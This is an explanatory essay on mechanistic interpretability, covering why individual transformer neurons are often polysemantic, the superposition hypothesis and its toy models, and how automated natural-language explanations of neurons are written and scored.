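# Why individual neurons are often hard to interpret, and what sparse autoencoder features mean

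## What a neuron is and what it means to interpret one

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training on data sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, so nobody has written down what any given part is for. The smallest part that researchers usually try to describe is the neuron. They have been describing neurons for more than a decade, first in networks that classify images and later in language models. The results often disappointed them because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field moved on to units that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns from the first network's activity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026)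 argued that neurons are usable units after all. Judging that dispute requires a fairly exact idea of what a neuron is.

### From tokens to the MLP layer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then converts each resulting vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probability that each token comes next.

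Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector is a running sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and carries everything one layer passes to a later one. When researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, they mean only that the component multiplies the stream by some weights and adds a vector to the stream.

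Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' contributions to the stream therefore cannot all stay separate.

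### One neuron written out

Most recent open models use gated neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector *g*, a linear input vector *u* and an output vector *d*. Let *x* be the residual stream at one token, after a routine rescaling. The neuron's activation on that token is the single number

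*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and the neuron adds *a* times *d* to the residual stream. The dot product *g* · *x* is large and positive when *x* points the same way as *g*, negative when it points the opposite way, and zero when the two are at right angles. Swish is the nonlinearity, Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero, with a shallow dip in between that never goes below about −0.28.

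The output vector is the same for every token, and only the activation changes. All a neuron can do, then, is push the residual stream forwards or backwards along one fixed line, by an amount that depends on how *x* lies relative to two other vectors. Some invented inputs show the possible cases:

| *g* · *x* | *u* · *x* | Swish(*g* · *x*) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
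| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero, and a gated neuron can fire in either direction. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which it is clearly wrong to treat Swish as ReLU, an older nonlinearity that sets every negative number to zero, though people often do. If Swish behaved like ReLU, the lower two rows would not exist. The four sign combinations can have quite different functions, so *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons, covers all four and not just the positive activations. The sign of an activation is only a convention, because flipping the signs of both *u* and *d* leaves the model's computation unchanged.

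### Why a neuron might be a natural unit, and why it might not

The activations of all the neurons in a layer can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one and −0.8 of another. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. It is not obvious that these axes deserve more attention than the infinitely many other directions.

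The argument for treating neurons as special directions rests on the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons with a plain ReLU receive the inputs (1, −1), they output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The rotation changes the computation, so the axes are not interchangeable with other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. There is some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with them.

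The residual stream has no such axes, at least in theory. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix of weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get an identical model with different coordinates. What coordinate 7 of the stream means therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. In practice, however, a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the stream's outsized coordinates disappeared. They concluded, without being sure, that the most likely cause of the outsized coordinates is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each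 weight separately.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether neurons are meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that they are, because concepts could lie along any direction. Researchers had already found that in word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This suggests that royalty and gender each have a direction, even though those spaces have no privileged axes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons for optimism about interpreting MLP neurons in language models, but they could rarely form a hypothesis about one. The exception was a set of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, many of which responded to clusters of short phrases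 with similar meanings.

Tigges and colleagues name three ways neurons could turn out to be the wrong unit for interpretation. Single neurons might rarely play any identifiable role, so that only groups or directions did. Each neuron might fire strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might exist but be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. These are separate failures, so evidence against one is not evidence against the others.

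### Three questions an explanation can answer

"This neuron is about book reviews" sounds like an explanation, but it could be an answer to any of three questions:

- What makes the neuron fire?
- What does it add to the output when it fires?
- What part does it play in a computation, given the neurons that drive it and the ones that depend on it?

Two neurons can fire on the same texts and have opposite effects. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a residual stream that already leans towards "review" as the next word. One neuron fires on that leaning and strengthens it, while another fires on it and weakens it. They call these effects enrichment and depletion. Someone who looked only at the texts on which each neuron fires would give both the same label. In conditional versions, the gate vector responds to something else, such as a context where a verb should come next, and the neuron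 strengthens or weakens "review" only there. Gerstner and Schütze compared the angles between input and output vectors in 12 models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend towards enrichment and those in later layers towards depletion.

A neuron's effect on the output is easier to determine in some layers than in others. In the last MLP layer, its effect on the next-token scores is a simple linear function of its activation and can be read off the weights. In earlier layers, later layers transform what the neuron adds, so its effect depends on its part in a computation. On that third question, Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that early enrichment neurons may help the model recall facts by adding detail to its representation of a thing before later layers look up something about it. The angles between vectors suggest this but cannot establish it.

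*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, also distinguishes the causes of a component's activity from its downstream effects. It counts a mechanism as understood only when researchers know it well enough to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. On this view, a description of a neuron is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test.

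Ablation, one of three common tools for testing, means switching a unit off and seeing what changes. The experimenter can set the activation to zero, which is simple but may put the network in a state it never normally enters. The experimenter can instead set it to its average over some dataset, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly does.

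Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With neurons, this can be as simple as turning a few of them up or down. Arora and colleagues changed a model's answers to questions about state capitals by adjusting small sets of neurons, some of which represented the intermediate step from a city to its state.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, using labelled examples, to predict some property of the text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restrict their probes to a few neurons, sometimes a single one, to find where a property is concentrated. What a probe detects depends on the examples used to train it. If a probe for politicians' names is trained with only random words as contrasting examples, it may detect people in general. A successful probe shows that activations correlate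 with a property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

### Early work on vision networks

Researchers first tried to interpret neurons in networks that classify images. The standard method was to collect the images that activated a neuron most strongly and look for what they had in common. Often the images shared a feature, such as a dog's face or a wheel, and it was natural to conclude that the neuron detected it.

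Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added a control to this method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the top images for single units and for random directions in the same layer, where each direction is a random mixture of all the layer's units. They then compared the two sets by eye, both for networks trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs. The random directions looked just as meaningful as the units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole and not in its individual axes, which are the units.

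Alternatively, the method may have been too weak to detect a difference. A handful of top images reveals little about the rest of a unit's behaviour, and people are good at finding themes. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of judging images by eye. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered, and a unit counted as a detector for that concept if it scored above 0.04. They then counted how many different concepts a layer had detectors for.

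Zhou and colleagues used that measure to repeat the comparison on 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. After a random rotation of the layer, 80% fewer concepts had a detector, and partial rotations caused proportionally smaller drops. The rotation had destroyed no information, and when they retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. Their results for heads help to explain the 2013 result. The top images along a mixed direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

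This is good evidence that the axes in that network were special, though a unit could count as a "detector" with an overlap of only 4%, which is a loose fit. The score covers only a unit's strongest activations. Human raters accepted the automatic labels for that layer 71% of the time, compared with 91% for labels written by people. A unit that responds only to something outside the list of concepts also scores badly. The score measures what makes a unit fire, not what the unit contributes. To find that out, researchers had to intervene on units, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) did for classifiers and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did for both classifiers and image generators.

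An axis that matches concepts far better than a random direction does can still mix several of them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes hidden units near the top of an image classifier that seemed to represent a mix of different things. Images generated to activate one such unit as strongly as possible showed a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the search started from.

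## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and superposition as an explanation

The unit whose strongest image blends a dog with a bathtub is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, whatever the cause. Superposition is one hypothesis about the cause. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, but a neuron may be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Superposition does imply polysemanticity when a layer has more features than neurons, because some neurons must then respond to more than one feature.

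*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the two standard examples. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. We can infer very little about a text from the fact that this second neuron fired.

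The number of things a neuron seems to respond to also depends on how much of its activity people look at. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorted them into five clusters by content, and had a language model describe each cluster. They found that one neuron, which earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic", responded to several quite different subjects.

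### More features than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature has a direction in a layer's activation space, and the layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer can read one feature without picking up another if their directions are at right angles. Otherwise it also picks up some of the other feature, which researchers call interference. A space with *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a network with more than *n* features to represent must either drop some or have some interference.

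Interference may be a minor problem. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Many features are also sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs, just as most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. Two features rarely interfere if they rarely occur together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues checked whether training would actually find this solution. They used synthetic data so that they would know the true features. Each input *x* is a list of feature values, and each value is zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to rebuild it:

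*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives each feature a score, which is the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The bias *b* shifts the scores before they pass through the ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with errors on important features counting for more.

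The number of features the network represented, out of five in two dimensions, depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU represents only as many features as it has dimensions, regardless of sparsity.

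*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity and the ReLU matter so much, using the smallest possible case of two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. The network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so *h* is the first minus the second. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and both look absent. That happens with probability *p*² and causes an error on each feature, so the total expected error is 2*p*². A network that used the dimension only for the first feature and always output zero for the second would have an expected error of *p*, which is larger when *p* is below 1/2.

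Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. A purely linear readout does not benefit from sparsity. It can account for at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the other pairs. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1. Then *h* lies along direction 1, and the five scores are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU removes the negative scores, but features 2 and 5 still have a false reading of 0.309.

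A negative bias can remove that too, but it also lowers the correct score, so the directions have to be longer to make up for it. Elhage and colleagues found this in their trained pentagons, which had a slight negative bias and directions longer than 1. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, the readout is exact:

| Feature | Angle | Score at length 1 | Score at length 1.203 | With bias | After ReLU |
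| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |

It is exact only for a feature at full strength, though. At half strength, the output for feature 1 would be 0.28 instead of 0.5, and below a strength of about 0.31 the output would be 0. A smaller bias lets some interference through but distorts weak features less.

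The readout can be badly wrong when an input contains two features. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their directions largely cancel. The readout then shows both as absent and shows feature 2, which isn't there, at 0.45. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, at least two of the five are present together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, that rises to 81%, and the pentagon would store them very poorly.

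Someone who doesn't know about the pentagon might look at one coordinate of *h* at a time. Suppose direction 1 lies along the horizontal axis and all lengths are 1. The horizontal coordinate is then 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. The vertical coordinate is zero for feature 1, positive for features 2 and 3, and negative for features 4 and 5. Each coordinate responds to several features, even though the network can recover any feature that occurs alone. Rotating the pentagon doesn't help, because two axes can't line up with five directions.

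These coordinates aren't strictly neurons, because the toy model's hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. Neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser, and some networks had both kinds. Their published figures show the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, though they say that typical runs often looked similar. A more serious weakness is that this task doesn't need the hidden ReLU, and the trained networks bypass it wherever possible. They then trained small networks to compute absolute values, which does need the ReLU, and found that the networks could do this in superposition too.

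These experiments establish that ordinary training can produce superposition. They provide much less evidence about how common it is, because Elhage and colleagues gave their data sparse features that outnumbered the model's dimensions, and these conditions favor superposition. The researchers called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

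A neuron can respond to several features simply because the features don't lie along the neuron axes. For example, suppose feature A raises each of two neurons by 0.71, while feature B raises one by 0.71 and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons' responses. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read each feature to a given accuracy.

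Even in a privileged basis, some computations use neurons that each respond to a mixture of quantities. One way to multiply *x* by *y* is to use the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4. A layer that approximates the two squares needs neurons that respond to *x* + *y* and to *x* − *y*. A researcher who varies *x* and *y* separately will find that each of these neurons responds to both. Superposition doesn't explain this, because the layer has only two quantities to represent.

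Another possibility is a nonlinear code, in which a feature has no fixed direction. An activation near 1 might stand for one concept and an activation near 3 for another, so a later layer would have to check which range the activation fell in. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept responded to others, but their activations for different concepts fell into distinct ranges with little overlap. This pattern is consistent with a nonlinear code, but a neuron that tracks one property by degrees could also produce it. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks rely much on nonlinear codes, because the next layer couldn't decode them in a single step.

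The third possibility is a compositional code, in which only a combination of neurons identifies anything. For example, three neurons that are each on or off can give eight animals distinct codes, from 000 to 111. Each neuron then fires for four animals, which may have nothing in common. Whether this counts as superposition depends partly on what we count as a feature. If we count the three digits, each feature has its own neuron, but if we count the eight animals, there are eight features in three dimensions.

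Training can also favour polysemantic neurons when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Every input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 on a quarter of inputs, but must split its probability among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

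They found this example through a failed experiment. Hoping to get interpretable neurons, they had trained language models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret.

Accidents of training may also play a part. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which networks had enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron. Pressure towards sparse activations, or noise, then kept them there.

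Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemanticity in real language models, relative to other causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls superposition a hypothesis that has not been established in large language models. It adds that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, can find interpretable features even without superposition. The success of those methods is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem.

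### Evidence from language models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each of more than 100 features, they varied the number of neurons a probe could use to detect it from 256 down to 1. A feature that a probe can detect well with one neuron may have a neuron of its own, while a feature that requires a handful may be in superposition.

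Gurnee and colleagues' best case for superposition concerns compound words. "Social security" is two tokens and means something that neither token means alone, so a model needs some way to recognise the pair. They tested 21 such compounds, training each probe to tell the full pair from other pairs that shared only one of its words. Many single neurons in the early layers did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired for "prime factors" and for "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

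That neuron also shows that judging neurons by their top examples can be misleading. On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron detected very specific German words.

A model could use such neurons in combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three in one layer that all fired for "social security". Each also fired for many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases were mostly different for each neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Word pairs are close to an ideal case for sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given token, so in terms of the pentagon, two such features are never present at once.

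The weights also suggest superposition. The pentagon needed long directions and a negative bias, and a similar idealised model of phrase detection predicts neurons with large input weights and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the early layers of all seven models. They estimate that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

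This is good evidence that early layers recognise phrases through groups of shared neurons, but weaker evidence that features outnumber neurons. An MLP layer in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, far more than the 21 compounds. The rest of the argument is a plausible inference from the number of common phrases in a language, not a count of what the model represents.

A probe that needs several neurons to work well is also ambiguous evidence of superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one each for being alive, being female and soccer. A probe would then do badly with one of these neurons and well with all three, even without superposition.

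The same study found neurons that seemed dedicated to one thing, mostly in the middle layers. These responded to the general context of a passage, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or US patent office documents. One neuron fired on the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use the word. Gurnee and colleagues ablated these neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase from ablating one neuron was only 0.2%.

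The ablations make it likely that the models use these neurons for those contexts, although any single neuron matters little in a large model. It is hard to prove that such a neuron is monosemantic, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary text. The French neuron also fired on French names in English text. Overall, some neurons seem to be dedicated to one property and others shared, much as the toy models would lead us to expect. Gurnee and colleagues propose that broad, important properties each get their own neuron, while the many rarer, specific phrases have to share.

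### When two things count as unrelated

The discussion so far has relied on someone judging that two things are unrelated, and that judgment depends on what the person knows. Suppose a neuron fires on 7, 31 and 101 but not on 9 or 33. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers would think it responds to an arbitrary set of numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues found milder versions of this. One neuron they studied identified titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. The neuron looks polysemantic when labeled "paper titles" but not when labeled "titles and headings." Another neuron, which identified hockey players, was better described as a neuron for Canada.

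Elhage and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition of "feature" to settle such cases. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat face or car front" is a feature too, and no neuron is polysemantic. If features are concepts that people understand, a network can't have one that people have yet to discover. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to a network that nobody has trained.

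Automatic scores also depend on an observer's standard for what is related. In Kopf and colleagues' score, that standard comes from a model that turns sentences into vectors. They call a neuron more polysemantic when its five cluster descriptions are less similar according to this model.

A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers looks polysemantic if we group its inputs by meaning, but like a detector for one word if we group them by spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 ambiguous words in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. In every model, MLP activations were more similar for pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses than for pairs that used different words in the same sense. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for same-word pairs and 0.076 for same-sense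 pairs.

Ait Hou and Hwa also identified neurons in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that fired reliably for a particular word and much less for others. Two thirds of these neurons barely distinguished the word's senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them sharply. They argue that such neurons should not count as evidence of superposition, because they respond to a word form rather than to two concepts that the model represents with the same neuron.

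Their method partly favors this result, because they recorded activations at the ambiguous word itself, where the model has just received that word as input. On their measure of how far word form outweighs meaning, token vectors score between 0.71 and 0.88 across models before any layer has processed them. In GPT-2, the score falls from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers. Much of the overlap may therefore come from the input and fade as the model computes the word's meaning.

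The neuron for "bank" has a short description that covers both senses, but no one has found one for the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. The second kind seems to be more common. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2 lost that label. The average across layers was about 10%. They consider these figures conservative lower bounds, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word-form neurons for each word.

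## How well written explanations fit neurons

Some neurons are hard to describe, such as one that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. To learn how common such neurons are, researchers have to describe many neurons and measure how well each description fits. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both steps in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used the company's GPT-4 model to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

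Most of the descriptions fitted badly. A neuron may have no short description, or it may have a good one that GPT-4 failed to find. The scoring may also be inaccurate, giving a good description a low score or a bad one a high score.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 short texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neurons' activations on every token. They then took three steps for each neuron:

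1. GPT-4 reads some of the 20 texts on which the neuron fired most strongly, with the activation marked on each token. It writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 simulates the neuron. It sees the explanation and a set of texts, but no real activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the real and the simulated activations. This is the explanation score.

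If the real activations on *n* tokens are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the simulated ones are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*a*ᵢ − *μ*ₐ)(*s*ᵢ − *μ*ₛ) / (*σ*ₐ *σ*ₛ)

where *μ* is a mean and *σ* a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The square of the score is the share of the variance in the real activations that the simulation accounts for, after rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

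Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 8, 0, 0, 4 and 0, and the simulator predicts 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The score is 0.875, even though the prediction missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired, because strong activations affect the score much more than weak ones.

The score also depends on which texts are used to compute it. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random texts may contain no firings. In their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that a polysemantic neuron may also have no simple explanation that covers everything it does. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, which mixes texts that made the neuron fire very strongly with random texts. The scores in their published data come from five texts of each kind.

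Correlation doesn't show whether an explanation's errors matter to the model. For that, Bills and colleagues had a second measure, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and checked how far the next-token probabilities moved:

ablation score = 1 − (change when using simulated activations) / (change when using the neuron's average activation)

The ablation score is 1 for a perfect simulation of a neuron and 0 for a simulation no better than the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run widely, so "Language models can explain neurons in language models" mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. Because the ablation score is a ratio, a neuron that barely affects the output can still get a high score.

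### Scores for 307,200 neurons

The average explanation score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. Bills and colleagues found 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) whose explanations scored about 0.7 or higher, which means they captured at least about half the variance. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply for larger models.

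GPT-4's limitations partly explain the low scores. People who wrote explanations for the same project scored higher, though still low. Scores rose slowly as the team used more capable models to write the explanations. They also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and rewrote its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

Counterexamples help because an explainer that is shown only strong firings tends to describe them too broadly. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If an explainer is never shown a "stop" on which the unit doesn't fire, it might call this a unit for the word "stop". *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to separate a neuron's meanings and revise the explanation, and gets higher correlations than methods that write an explanation in one pass.

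The low scores of explanations written by people may be partly due to the scoring method, rather than the neurons alone. Those explanations were also scored using a simulator, and Atkinson and Feucht note that simulators were still worse than people at predicting activations.

A different experiment gives stronger evidence that neurons are harder to explain than some other directions. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10 and adjusted them repeatedly. Each time, GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated its activations, and the researchers then shifted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718.

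The method for writing and scoring explanations was the same for neurons and directions, so GPT-4's limits can't fully explain the low scores for neurons. However, the comparison favors the directions, because the procedure selected them for their high scores, while the neurons weren't selected by any criterion. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model uses those directions.

Even an explanation with a perfect score would only describe what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well either way. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for some SAE latents, describing the effect on the output works where descriptions of the input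 fail.

### What the strongest firings leave out

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample of one million. Its 300 strongest firings are all on the word "Canada", and it fires every time that word appears. The other 700 firings are on other words. An explainer given only the strongest firings would output "Canada".

Precision is the share of the tokens covered by the explanation on which the neuron really fires. Here it is 300 out of 300, or 100%. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the explanation covers, which is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

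F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46

The correlation for the same explanation could be almost anything, depending on how weak the other firings are. The table assumes that the activation is always 10 on "Canada" and that the simulator predicts a firing on exactly those 300 tokens:

| Activation on the other 700 tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation over all tokens |
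| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The higher number in the first row is defensible, since weak activations add little to the residual stream. But in the second row, the other 700 firings are nearly as strong, and top-and-random scoring would probably miss them too. Each text in Bills and colleagues' data is 64 tokens long, so five random texts contain 320 tokens. If the 700 firings are scattered evenly through the million tokens, there is an 80% chance that the random texts include none of them. If they include none, and the five top texts contain only firings on "Canada", the explanation gets a perfect score.

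The explanation is incomplete in both rows, but not always because of the explainer. If the other 700 firings are on the names of other countries, a better explainer would have written "countries". If they have nothing in common, the neuron has no short description, and the explainer could not have done much better. The score on top-and-random texts is also flawed, because it hides that the explanation is incomplete.

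### Testing the best-scoring explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the explanations that looked most trustworthy. They randomly selected 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in OpenAI's data with scores of at least 0.8, a group that makes up 0.6% of the total.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To test precision, they had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the rest.

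The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. The neurons did not fire on about a third of the examples that should have activated them according to the explanations, and the explanations failed to predict half of the firings. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so the real ones did contain information. But the explanation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 across these 300 neurons, so it did not show which explanations were better.

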